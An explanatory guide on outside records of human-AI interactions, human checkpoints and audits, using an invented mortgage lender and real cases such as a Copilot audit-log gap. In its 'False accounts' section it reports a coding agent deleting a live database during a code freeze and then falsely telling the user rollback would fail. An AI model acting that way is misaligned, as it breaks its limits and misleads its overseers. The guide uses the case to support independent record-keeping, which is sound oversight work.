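# Keeping records of human-AI interactions outside the AI system, and designing and auditing human checkpoints

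## Records, human checkpoints and audits: the basic ideas

Banks, benefit offices and emergency call centres use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions about individual people. When such a decision goes wrong, or the person concerned complains, the organisation has to establish what someone asked the AI system for, what the system produced, whether anyone looked at the output and accepted or changed it, and what action followed. An *interaction record* holds these facts for one case. An *outside record* is an interaction record kept where neither the AI product nor the people who run it can change it unnoticed.

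Organisations rely on *human checkpoints* to stop errors, which records alone cannot do. A checkpoint is a defined point at which a named person must approve, change, reject or stop something before work goes on, or must review it afterwards. An auditor later uses the records to find out whether the checks took place, and tests whether they would have stopped a mistake.

### An invented lender

One example will serve throughout. It is invented, and its figures are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

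A mortgage lender buys an AI system from a software company. For each application, the system reads the applicant's income and payment history and drafts a decision. A loan officer then approves the draft or changes it. The lender makes 10,000 decisions a month, or 500 a day, assuming twenty working days. Two percent of the drafts are wrong, meaning that the lender's own rules, correctly applied to the full file, give a different answer. That makes 200 wrong drafts a month, or ten a working day. A review takes four minutes.

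At four minutes each, 500 reviews take a little over 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for about five officers. Each officer sees roughly a hundred drafts a day, of which two are wrong. If the officers together stop 150 of the month's 200 wrong drafts, their *catch rate* (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop) is 75%, and 50 wrong decisions still go out to applicants. The example does not give the actual catch rate because a real lender would not know it, since nobody marks the wrong drafts in advance. The lender would also have to estimate the share of drafts that are wrong, set at 2% here.

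European law calls the software company in this example the *provider* and the lender the *deployer*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the European Union's general law on AI, gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A lender that built a system for its own branches would be both.

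The split affects who can prove what. The software company knows how it trained and tested the system, while the lender knows which officer signed and whether the money went out. Many software firms build their products on a model rented from a larger developer, and in those cases the developer has some of the information too.

### What European law requires, and when

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and an annex lists the uses that qualify. These include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection. *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission's AI Act help desk, describes a case very close to the lender's, in which a system scores a person's creditworthiness from payment behaviour and income to support a mortgage decision. A system that only values the house, or only helps applicants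 fill in the form, falls outside the category.

Having a loan officer make the final decision does not change this, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and human involvement has "no effect on the classification". The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the presence of oversight can hardly show that a system is not high-risk. A provider may, however, cite the human role as evidence that its system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and may claim an exemption on that ground if the system does not profile individuals. Adding a reviewer to a system that scores applicants would not be enough to qualify for the exemption.

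High-risk status brings duties to log the system's operation, to keep the logs and to arrange human oversight, among others. None of these applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them a few days before that date. The text in the Official Journal, in force since 27 July 2026, sets two new dates:

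| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A lender designing its records today therefore has no official European standard to follow for logging or oversight.

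The Omnibus also preserves a grace period that could matter more to the lender than the postponement. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only if the design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model goes on sale. The lender could buy a product in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 without taking on the high-risk duties, as long as the design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how many AI products will go two years without a significant change, and the answer depends largely on whether a routine model update counts as one.

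### The lifecycle and the people in it

The lender's officers work at one stage of the system's life. People make consequential decisions at the others too.

In *data and training*, the provider collects past cases and fits the system to them. In *evaluation and release*, it runs the system on separate test data to confirm that it works as expected, and someone approves it for sale. The Act's list of technical documents already implies a human checkpoint here, since it requires test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". In *use*, the lender applies the system in its daily work. *Monitoring* happens at the same time. The provider gathers experience from its customers and looks for faults to correct, while the lender watches its own results. At *retirement*, someone takes the system out of service. The records must be kept after that, because a mortgage can run for decades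 and a borrower may challenge the decision long after the system is retired.

A system can return to an earlier stage. Under the Act, a provider makes a "substantial modification" when it changes the system in a way that it did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. In practice, the system then returns to the evaluation stage.

Some errors are easier to find at one stage than at another. Suppose the training data contained few self-employed borrowers, and the system rates them too low. Each wrong draft, on its own, looks like a cautious decision about someone with an irregular income, and an officer with four minutes will probably accept it. An analyst who sorts a month's refusals by type of employment might see the problem in an afternoon. So a checkpoint in daily use cannot replace one in monitoring, however conscientious the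 officers are.

Within the use stage, there are three common ways to place a person:

- *Human in the loop*: the AI output takes effect only after a person's decision. The lender works this way.
- *Human on the loop*: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The lender would have this arrangement if decisions went out automatically and an officer followed them on a screen, with a button to halt them.
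- *After the fact*: a person reviews cases that are already complete, perhaps a few hundred a month.

Keeping a person in the loop adds work with every case. Having someone watch the system instead takes less work, but a wrong refusal may reach the applicant before anyone reacts. Review after the fact cannot prevent the error in the case under review, though the lender can still correct it, and a reviewer who is free of the daily queue is more likely to notice a pattern.

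Writers on the subject use "human oversight" more narrowly than this. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) accept that people have a role during design, at run time and afterwards, but reserve the term mostly for run time. They also separate the overseer from the user. A patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot is a user, and the overseer is whoever monitors those conversations for signs of danger. The loan officer fits this distinction awkwardly, because the officer uses the draft to get through the day's files and is also the person the lender relies on to catch its errors.

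Ditz and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research, and each suggests a way the lender's checkpoint could fail. Overseers need *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the system and the effects of their own interventions. An officer who has never learned where the system tends to go wrong doesn't know enough. Overseers also need *causal power*, which an officer lacks if the software offers no way to change a draft. They need *self-control*, which suffers from fatigue, so the last files of the day are the obvious place to look for lapses. Finally, they need *fitting intentions*, and a bonus for each file closed gives an officer a reason to approve quickly.

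### Logs, audit trails and the system's own account

When someone asks the lender what happened in a particular case, it may have three quite different kinds of material to offer.

An *operational log* is a file that software writes for the engineers who keep it running. It typically holds times, error codes and response speeds, and sometimes the text of requests and answers. Engineers turn up the level of detail to look for a fault and turn it down afterwards, and they often let new entries overwrite old ones to save space. This suits their work, but the log may show that a request on 3 March took 1.8 seconds and returned no error, and not show which officer approved the draft.

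An *audit trail* is a record made for someone else to check. It has to cover every case, including routine ones, and connect each request to the output, the named person's decision and the action that followed. It also needs protection against later changes. An operational log can supply some of the entries, but keeping it for longer does not make it an audit trail.

The *system's own account* is text in which the AI system describes what it did or why. A mortgage draft might include the sentence "Income checked against three months of bank statements." The system can generate that sentence whether or not any check took place. Ditz and colleagues also point to research on attacks that manipulate a system's explanations to hide the real reasons for its decisions. The lender should still keep the sentence, because the officer read it and may have relied on it. It is good evidence of what the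 officer saw, but very weak evidence that the bank statements were checked, unless a separate record shows that the system opened the files.

Many organisations do not have an adequate audit trail. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists poor documentation and the lack of effective logging among the main organisational obstacles to auditing AI. It also reports that developers who work on several projects at once tend to see documentation as slow and optional.

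### What an auditor does

Verma and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. Independence is the part that organisations most easily lose. Diakopoulos (2026) suggests in *Auditing AI Behavior* that when a product team examines its own product, "evaluation" or "assurance" is the better word. An internal audit unit can do useful work if it has enough power and distance from that team, but outsiders tend to trust its findings less, partly because they rarely get to read them. External auditors are more credible but depend on others for access. Diakopoulos also stresses that an audit only produces information, which somebody else then has to act on.

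An audit starts from a *risk*, such as a wrong draft becoming a real mortgage decision at the lender. The auditor looks for the *control*, the procedure meant to prevent or detect that error, which here is the officer's review. The auditor then applies two tests, which can give different results.

*Design effectiveness* is whether the control would work if people carried it out as written. Suppose the lender's manual requires officers to compare each draft with the applicant's documents before approving it. The auditor asks whether the officer's screen displays those documents, whether four minutes is long enough to read them, and whether an officer may overrule the draft. If the screen shows only the system's summary, the control fails on design, and the auditor would have little reason to check how faithfully officers followed it.

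*Operating effectiveness* is whether people carried out the control, and whether it worked, throughout the period under audit. The lender makes 120,000 decisions a year, and the auditor has to establish that an officer approved each one before it took effect, including in August, when half the staff are on holiday. This shows only that the control took place. The lender would have the same 120,000 approvals whether officers read every file or clicked "approve" without reading. To tell which happened, the auditor needs evidence about errors and what the officers did with them.

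Both tests depend heavily on where the evidence comes from. If the lending department picks fifty files to show the auditor, it will probably pick good ones. If the software company exports the log, the auditor sees only what the company's product captured and the export included. If officers know which week the auditor will examine, they may read more carefully that week. Auditors therefore prefer evidence that the audited party could not have shaped. They choose the files themselves from a list that someone else keeps, such as the payment department's record of mortgages paid out. Refused applicants don't appear in that record, so for refusals the auditor needs another source, perhaps the mailing contractor's list of letters sent.

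## Why the record should be kept outside the AI product

The lender's AI system, like most business software, comes with its own log. When a borrower complains, the lender will naturally look there first, because the log already exists and dates from the time of the decision. A lender with no other record depends entirely on the software company to log every case and keep the entries unaltered. Relying on the company in this way can fail in five ways: omission, control by an interested party, false accounts, loss and fragmentation. A remedy for one often does nothing for another, so it helps to consider them separately.

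### Omission

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee has it summarise a file, Microsoft's audit log should show that Copilot opened the file on the employee's behalf. Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a security-training firm, reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that in July 2025 he found the log sometimes omitted this. He came across the problem while testing a feature his firm was developing that used the log. The gap could arise by chance, but an employee could also cause it deliberately, for instance to hide that they had read confidential files before leaving for a competitor.

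Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman describes the log as empty in these cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), by specialists in Microsoft's software, describes a narrower fault, in which the log had an entry for the exchange but the entry lacked the file's name. Under either account, an investigator trying to learn who read a particular file would find nothing by searching for that file. If the második account is right, though, an administrator could look for the fault by searching for entries without a file name.

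Microsoft fixed the flaw on 17 August 2025. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier, so some customers' logs may have had gaps for a year or more. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, mentions no specific harm. This is not very reassuring, because customers would have looked for signs of harm in those same logs.

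A similar gap appeared weeks later in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Datadog Security Labs found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool did not log four kinds of administrative events, including some that affected agents' authentication and logging. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four then became unreliable again.

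Other gaps occur even when logging works as intended, because the product's maker has not yet decided to log certain actions. Customers rarely have a list of what is missing. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told customers that its main audit log would now include administrators' actions in managing Copilot agents. Until then, a customer who found no such entry in that log could not conclude that nobody had changed an agent.

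### Control by an interested party

Korman asked Microsoft whether the flaw would receive a CVE number, which would identify it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it would not, because it issues these numbers when customers must act to stay protected, and this fix would install automatically. It had also rated the flaw "important", a step below "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the matter. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same outline, but qualifies the decision not to notify customers with "reportedly". According to heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, Microsoft had known of the vulnerability for months.

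Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for the repair but not for the log, because an automatic update does not restore entries missing from earlier months. A hospital that relied on the log to prove who had opened patients' files needed to look for other evidence, but it could not know that.

Korman does not allege that Microsoft altered any entries, but in his account it decided how serious the fault in its own product was and who would hear about it. The invented lender could face the same problem. If a bad draft leads to a dispute with the software company over who should compensate the borrower, that company holds the log that would settle it.

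The lender also has a stake in the record, because in a dispute with a borrower it would want the record to show a careful review. Moving the log from the software company's servers to a folder that the lending department can edit therefore helps the borrower very little.

### False accounts

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software. He had imposed a "code freeze", a period in which nothing may change the live system, but the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin that the rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data himself. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then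 Denies It*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups.

The agent also produced a confession, which the press quoted widely, that described running unauthorised commands and "panicking" when its queries came back empty. The confession came from the same source as the false statement about the rollback and deserves the same caution. The deletion is well established because Masad confirmed it publicly, but the panic has no such support. A record that listed panic as the cause of the incident would treat the agent's output as a finding. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

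The lender risks filing statements of this kind as facts if the AI system writes its own log entries, or if the lender's only record is a copy of the conversation. Safe storage doesn't help, since even a perfect copy of Lemkin's chat would include the false statement about the rollback. As with the sentence about bank statements in a mortgage draft, the lender needs a separate record, made where the action took place. In Lemkin's case, that would be the database's own history.

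### Loss

Korman ran into this problem while writing up the first one. He wanted to show a screenshot of a conversation in which the gap had arisen by chance, but Copilot had shortened his chat history and he could no longer see the conversation. The loss was small, but it happened within weeks, even though he knew the conversation was evidence.

A customer's access to its records may also depend on how much it pays. Pistachio notes that the US government objected when Microsoft charged extra for audit logs, and that a senator called such logging an essential security feature. A lender that moves to a cheaper plan could lose part of its history, and one that changes supplier could lose all of it on the day the account closes. If the lender's contract with the software company ends after three years and a borrower challenges a refusal in the fourth, the record is on the servers of a company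 the lender no longer does business with.

### Fragmentation

Even a complete and accurate log covers only one product. Suppose an applicant's payslip shows a monthly income of 3,900, but a document-reading tool misreads it as 8,900 and passes that figure to the AI system. At 10:12 the AI system drafts an approval based on 8,900. At 10:14 an officer notices the misreading and corrects the figure in the loan system, but nobody asks for a new draft, and at 10:20 the officer approves the old one. The document tool's log shows 8,900, the AI system's log shows a draft consistent with 8,900, and the loan system shows an approved mortgage with an income of 3,900. Each log is accurate, so someone can find the error only by comparing all three, which requires a shared case number and synchronized clocks.

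Suppliers to the mortgage industry have begun to sell solutions to this problem. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* describes a guide from one such supplier, TRUE. The guide lists the evidence a lender needs for each extracted figure: where it came from, how someone validated it, whether a user changed it and how it reached the lender's main system. TRUE has an interest in lenders believing they need this evidence, but the list matches the points at which someone could have caught the 8,900. Chang's (2026) opinion piece, *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, adds that an AI system may not give the same answer twice. A lender therefore cannot rely on rerunning a case to fill a gap between suppliers' logs.

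American lenders must also satisfy a large customer, Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from them. Its conditions are in a letter, *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which is dated 8 April 2026 and took effect on 6 August. Fannie Mae updated the letter on 21 October, according to its *Servicing Policy Communications*. Under the April text, a lender must promptly disclose on request what kinds of AI it uses, why and how it uses them, and with what safeguards. It must also govern its suppliers' use of AI by rules "no less protective" than those in the letter. The April text doesn't prescribe any form of log or require TRUE's figure-by-figure evidence, though it lets Fannie Mae request "such other information" as it may require. A lender that can describe only its own part of the process would struggle to answer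 a question about a supplier's part.

### Four degrees of "outside"

A record can be further from the AI product or closer to it:

- *Kept in the product.* The software company's system writes and stores the record, and the lender looks it up on a screen.
- *Exported from the product.* The lender copies that same record to its own storage, perhaps every night.
- *Captured independently.* Software that the software company does not run records each exchange as it happens.
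- *Lodged with a third party.* The lender deposits the independently captured record with an outside body such as an archive. Alternatively it deposits only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the record that no longer matches if anyone changes the record.

The table shows how far each arrangement cures each failure.

| Failure | Kept in the product | Exported | Captured independently | Lodged with a third party |
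|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No | No | Yes, for whatever passes the recorder | No further gain |
| Control by an interested party | No | Only against later changes by the software company | Against the software company, but not the lender's own staff | Against both, from the moment of deposit |
| False accounts | Only if ordinary program code, and not the AI, writes the entries | Same as in the product | Yes, if the recorder covers actions as well as conversation | No further gain |
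| Loss | No | Yes, for entries copied in time | Yes | Yes, but a fingerprint alone restores nothing |
| Fragmentation | No | Partly, if the products share a case number | Yes, if recorders cover every handover | No further gain |

Exporting the product's log is inexpensive and protects against losing the records. The export can count as an outside record if the lender stores it where neither the software company nor the lending department can alter it unnoticed. But it contains only what the product logged. If a customer had exported Microsoft's audit log every night in the summer of 2025, the same files would have been missing from the exported copy.

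Lodging is similarly limited because it fixes a record at a moment in time but adds nothing to its contents. A lender that skipped independent capture and lodged the software company's export would have an incomplete record that nobody could tamper with. So the biggest step is from export to independent capture, because that is the first arrangement in which someone other than the product's maker decides what goes into the record.

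### Self-recording and independent recording

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for AI agents and distinguishes two ways of recording, based on which component writes the entries. In *self-recording*, the agent logs its own actions. Sharif allows this for agents with weak or no proof of identity, but warns that such an agent could omit or alter entries without anyone outside detecting it. In *independent recording*, a separate component writes the log, such as a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through and that writes each entry before forwarding the request. The gateway should sign its entries with a cryptographic key that the agent does not have. Sharif recommends independent recording for all agents with better-established identities, and wants the first entry of every log to state which method is in use.

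The timing of log entries also matters, because an approval logged after a payment cannot prove that the payment was held until it was approved. For high-risk systems, Sharif therefore requires an entry before any action that moves money or changes outside data, and expects a second entry afterwards with the result.

Sharif trusts a separate recorder because it "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is true of a gateway run by the lender's security department, but not of one that the software company sells together with the agent, because the company has the same incentives for both. Sharif's test concerns separate components, but a lender also needs separate organisations, or at least separate departments. An even weaker form of independent recording is also permitted, in which an outside monitor works from notifications of the agent's actions. If the agent sends those notifications,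 any action it doesn't report goes unrecorded.

Suppliers may present the document as more official than it is. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and it is not itself a standard. Sharif is its only author, it expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it, and according to its cover page it should be cited only as "work in progress". It also gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, which the European Union had by then postponed. The distinction between the two kinds of recording is sound without official backing, but there is no "IETF standard for agent logs", so a supplier's claim to comply with one would be false.

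### The case against

An outside record costs money, mainly to build the recorder, adapt it whenever the AI product changes and have someone on call when it breaks. Storage adds little, since at a megabyte per case the lender's 10,000 monthly decisions take up only ten gigabytes. If every request passes through a gateway, a gateway failure can also stop the business. If it fails for an hour in an eight-hour day, the lender either holds up about sixty decisions or lets them through unrecorded, and it should decide in advance which it prefers.

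A more serious objection is that the lender creates a second store of payslips, debts and family circumstances, which thieves can steal and staff can misuse. Sharif's format logs only fingerprints of requests and answers, not their raw text. But nobody can recover what the officer read from a fingerprint, so a lender that wants to reconstruct a decision still has to keep the text somewhere.

Opponents in court can also demand any records the lender has kept. Office 365 for IT Pros notes, half in jest, that solid audit data is a good thing unless you are the lawyer who may have to hand it over. This is a drawback for the lender's legal department, but it helps borrowers with justified complaints, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept it as a reason to keep poor records.

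The objection I would expect engineers to press hardest is that an outside recorder sees less than the product does.

The gateway records the request and the answer, but not which documents the system retrieved, which version of the model produced the answer, or what intermediate steps the software took. If the software company switches to a new model overnight, the outside record shows only that similar applications received different drafts the next day. Sharif's format has a field for the model's name, but a gateway can fill it in only if the product reports the name. The lender has to ask the supplier for the rest. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Vendor Audits* argues that the usual assurance, an independent auditor's report on a supplier's security controls, is no longer enough for mortgage lenders, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the other large government-sponsored buyer of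 mortgages, now require lenders to govern their suppliers' use of AI.

The Copilot flaw illustrates the objection well, even though it is also the best-known argument for outside records. Copilot opened the files inside Microsoft's own cloud, so a recorder on the customer's side would have captured the employee's question and Copilot's summary, but could not have established which file Copilot opened.

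### Keeping both and comparing them

An organisation can also keep the product's log and compare it with the outside record. In the Copilot case, this would probably have worked. The outside record would have contained an exchange in which Copilot summarised a document, while Microsoft's log would have listed no file for that exchange. A few such mismatches would have exposed the fault even if nobody knew its cause. Korman made essentially this comparison by hand when he checked the log for an entry matching what he had asked Copilot to do.

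Suppose the lender's outside record holds 10,000 exchanges for March and the product's log holds 9,970. The lender can ask the software company why thirty entries are missing. An entry that appears only in the product's log matters just as much, because it suggests that someone reached the AI system by a route that bypasses the recorder. Auditors call this matching of two independently made records *reconciliation*.

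Comparing the two records is useful only if they are independent. An export of the product's log will match the log even when the log is wrong. Even independent records can both miss an event, such as an officer pasting an application into a private chatbot at home. Someone also has to compare the records before the product's log expires, so it is better to do this every month than to wait for a complaint.

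The lender can check the product's log against its own record only where the two overlap. The product's log may be the only evidence of the model version and the intermediate steps, which leaves the lender nothing to check those entries against. The lender can reduce this gap somewhat. If the AI system has to fetch applicants' documents from a store that the lender runs, the store's own log shows which files the system opened. The lender can also require the software company, by contract, to state the model version with every draft and to announce changes in advance. Those statements are still the software company's unverified claims, and the lender should label them as such in its files.

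How much of this is worth doing depends on the decision. A firm that uses AI to tidy up meeting minutes can manage with the product's log and an occasional export. The lender decides whether people can buy a home, and disputes may surface years later, so it has good reason to capture requests, drafts and approvals independently and to export the product's log for the rest. Lodging a daily fingerprint with an outside body adds little to the cost and is the only one of these measures that protects a borrower against the lender itself.

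## What to record and where to capture it

A lender that wants its own record of requests, drafts and approvals has to decide where in its systems to make it. The case of the misread payslip is a good way to test the options. On 3 March J. Smith, the loan officer, corrected the applicant's monthly income from 8,900 to 3,900 but approved the draft based on the higher figure. If the lender's rules cap the monthly instalment at 35% of income, it should have refused the loan, because the instalment of 1,400 is 16% of 8,900 but 36% of 3,900.

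### Five capture points

Smith clicks "Draft decision" in a browser, which sends a request to *middleware*, a program on the lender's own servers that connects the loan system to the AI product. The middleware fills in a *prompt template*, a set of instructions with blanks for the details of the case, and sends the completed prompt out through the network gateway. The AI product looks up documents, calculates whether the applicant can afford the loan and returns a draft, which appears on Smith's screen. When Smith approves it, the middleware writes the decision into the loan system.

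A *capture point* is a place on this route where the lender can make or collect a record.

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's computer | Clicks, typing and the screen as displayed | Work on other devices; requests between programs | The officer; staff who manage the computers |
| Middleware | Template, completed prompt, draft as received, approval | AI use by any other route; how the screen presented the draft | The lender's developers |
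| Network gateway | Traffic between the lender's network and the AI product | Mobile connections; steps inside the product | Network administrators |
| Software company's export interface | The product's own log, often with model version and files opened | Whatever the product did not log | The software company; the lender's administrators, through settings |
| Loan system | The decision, the final figures and the account that entered them | What the AI system produced, or whether anyone used it | Staff with editing rights; database administrators |

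Only a recording made on the officer's computer can show what was on the screen. This kind of recording is also the easiest to evade, since Smith could photograph a file and give it to a chatbot on a private phone. Staff may reasonably see screen recording as surveillance, so the lender would do better to capture only the window that contains the draft.

The gateway covers employees who use AI tools the lender never approved. Microsoft sells a service that does this kind of capture for other companies' AI apps, through the network or the browser, and charges by the number of records. A gateway must decrypt the traffic to read it. Otherwise it records only that a computer exchanged data with the AI company at 10:12. Even with decryption, it may record little if Smith works directly on the software company's website, because the browser might send only a case number and a command, and the product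 would assemble the prompt on the company's servers.

Middleware usually gives the fullest single record, but a fault in it can affect both the prompt and the record. For example, if a lender's middleware cuts payment histories off after ten pages but records the prompt before the cut, the record will include pages the AI system never received. The recorder should therefore copy the prompt as it leaves the middleware. A lender that buys a complete product may have no middleware of its own, so it has reason to ask before signing where prompts can be recorded.

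The export interface supplies details that the lender can't observe, but what it supplies depends on the product's settings. In Copilot Studio, for example, Microsoft excludes some channels from logging and lets administrators disable the audit logs. *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API* describes an interface that returns the records of one user account per request, so a customer who works from an outdated staff list would miss some people's exchanges without getting any error message.

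### The best evidence of what took effect

The AI system's log for 3 March ends with a recommendation and the middleware's record ends with an instruction to approve, but neither proves that the lender approved the loan. The connection might have failed after Smith's click, leaving an approval in the middleware's record and an undecided application in the loan system. It might instead have failed after the loan system recorded the approval, so that the middleware recorded an error and tried again. A manager might also have reversed the decision that afternoon without using the AI system.

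In each case, the lender acts on the decision recorded in the loan system, since the offer letter and the payment are based on it. Other people also have reasons to notice errors in that record, because a borrower will complain about an incorrect loan amount and the accounts department has to make the totals match, whereas an error in an AI log may go unnoticed for years.

For this to work, the loan system has to keep its history. Many business systems store only the current value of a field. Such a system would show the applicant's income as 3,900, with no sign that it had been 8,900 until 10:14. Shared accounts cause another common problem. If the middleware writes every decision under its own account, the loan system will record the middleware as the approver of all 10,000 decisions a month. The lender has to pass the officer's identity along with each decision.

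Even a good loan system cannot explain why the lender approved the loan. That takes records from the other capture points.

### A sample record

The full record of Smith's decision could look like this.

| Field | Entry for 3 March 2026 | Captured at |
|---|---|---|
| Linking identifier | Case M-48213, draft 1 | Middleware, which passes it to the other systems |
| Time | Request 10:12:04; draft received 10:12:31; income corrected 10:14:10; draft opened 10:19:22; approval 10:20:05; loan system entry 10:20:07 | Each system, by its own clock |
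| Person | J. Smith, loan officer, signed in to a personal account | Middleware |
| System and model version | Drafting product 5.2; model version 5.2-b, as stated by the supplier | Export interface |
| Prompt template | "Draft decision", version 14 | Middleware |
| Input | Monthly income 8,900, from the document tool; monthly instalment 1,400 | Middleware |
| Retrieved sources | February payslip; payment history dated 2 March; lending rules, version 9 | Export interface, checked against the lender's document store |
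| Tool calls | Affordability calculator: 1,400 ÷ 8,900 = 15.7%; limit 35%; result "pass" | Export interface |
| Output | "Approve. The instalment is 15.7% of income, within the 35% limit. No missed payments in 24 months." | Middleware |
| Officer's screen | "Recommendation: approve. Affordability: pass." No income figure. Open for 43 seconds; payslip link not clicked. Screenshot attached | Officer's computer |
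| Decision and reason | Approved without changes; reason chosen from a list: "Meets policy" | Middleware |
| Final action | Loan system entry 771903: approved, income 3,900 | Loan system |

The mistake is visible once both incomes are in the same record. A simple program could compare the input with the final action every night and list any mismatches.

That comparison depends on the linking identifier. The middleware should issue it before sending the request, and the loan system should store it with the decision. Without it, someone has to match entries by user and time, which goes wrong when an officer has two applications open. The record should include the draft number as well as the case number. If Smith had requested a new draft after correcting the income, the case would have two drafts with opposite recommendations, and the case number alone wouldn't show which one Smith approved.

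*Tool calls* are requests that the AI system makes to other programs, here a calculator. Recording them helps to locate an error. The calculator divided correctly, so the fault lay in the figure it received. The template's version number also helps to locate errors, because a developer who rewords the instructions can change thousands of drafts without changing the model. The lender should keep a copy of each retrieved document as it was at the time, or at least a fingerprint of it, because a file name alone won't show whether someone later replaced the payslip with a clearer scan.

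### What the officer saw

Many systems would reduce all this to "Approved by J. Smith, 10:20", from which an investigator could learn very little. Smith may have overlooked an income of 8,900 displayed on the screen, in which case the lender might look at workload or training. In the sample record, however, Smith had corrected the income six minutes earlier and then saw "Affordability: pass", with no figure beside it. Smith could naturally have assumed that the pass took the correction into account. The fault would then lie mainly with the software, which should have marked the draft as out of date. A third possibility is that the screen displayed such a warning and Smith dismissed it.

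With only the approval on file, the lender would probably blame Smith and leave the screen unchanged, and the next officer would make the same mistake.

The lender can keep a screenshot, or it can store the displayed data with the version number of the screen layout and rebuild the view later. Rebuilding takes less space and makes the content searchable, but it works only as long as someone maintains the old layouts. For a decision that a borrower may challenge in ten years, a screenshot is safer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, gives screenshots as an example of a log entry.

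The AI system's output does not reliably show what the user saw on screen. Microsoft says that Copilot Chat stores the prompt and response before it coordinates safety checks and returns the response to the user. A stored response could therefore be one that the checks blocked or that never reached the user.

A screenshot also doesn't prove that anyone read the screen. Smith can't have compared a payslip and two years of payments with the draft in 43 seconds, so a short viewing time can show that a proper check didn't happen. A long one doesn't show that it did, because an officer who leaves the window open for ten minutes may be away from the desk.

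Recording "Meets policy" as the reason adds almost nothing, because Smith could have chosen it without thinking. If the lender required a written reason for every approval, officers would soon paste in the same sentence each time. The lender would learn more by asking for reasons when an officer changes a draft, since those cases show where the system and its reviewers disagree. Sharif's proposed format for agent logs has a field for human overrides, which holds the person's identifier, the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. That field stays empty when an officer accepts a draft unchanged, and it has no place for what was on the screen.

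### Recording before and after the action

Sharif wants high-risk systems to log consequential actions both before and after they happen, with the recorder labeling each entry by when it was written. When an agent refuses an action or refers it to a person, Sharif accepts only an entry written beforehand.

Comparing the two entries can reveal faults. At 10:20:05 the middleware records that Smith has authorised the approval, and at 10:20:07 it records that the loan system has accepted it. If the second entry is missing, either the action failed or the middleware failed to record it, and the loan system will show which. If the first entry is missing, a decision may have taken effect without going through the officer, and the lender should investigate at once.

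The label is weak evidence, because a recorder can write "before" on an entry it makes afterwards. Sharif treats that as a breach of the format, but the format cannot prevent it. The evidence is stronger if the loan system rejects any approval that does not carry the number of an existing authorisation entry.

The recorded order of events also depends on the clocks. Only two seconds separate Smith's approval from the loan system's entry, so if the loan system's clock was three seconds slow, the loan would appear to have been approved before Smith clicked. The ISO/IEC draft requires the system's technical documentation to explain and justify how accurate its timestamps are. The lender should ask for that explanation and check its own clocks.

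### Metadata and full text

*Metadata* are facts about an exchange, such as who took part, when and in which program, but not the words themselves. Many ready-made logs contain little else. Microsoft's unified audit log, which covers its office products, is an important example because many organisations already have it. Microsoft's list of common fields includes an identifier for each Copilot prompt and response and a marker showing which of the two it is, but no field for the text. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft states that the audit logs contain only an identifier for the transcript, not the full text.

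Customers can easily miss this. *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* (Lepakshi, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, first lists "prompt content" among the log's metadata, but later says that a table built from the same log does not show prompts or responses and is not sufficient for a compliance audit. Microsoft's reference pages support the later statement.

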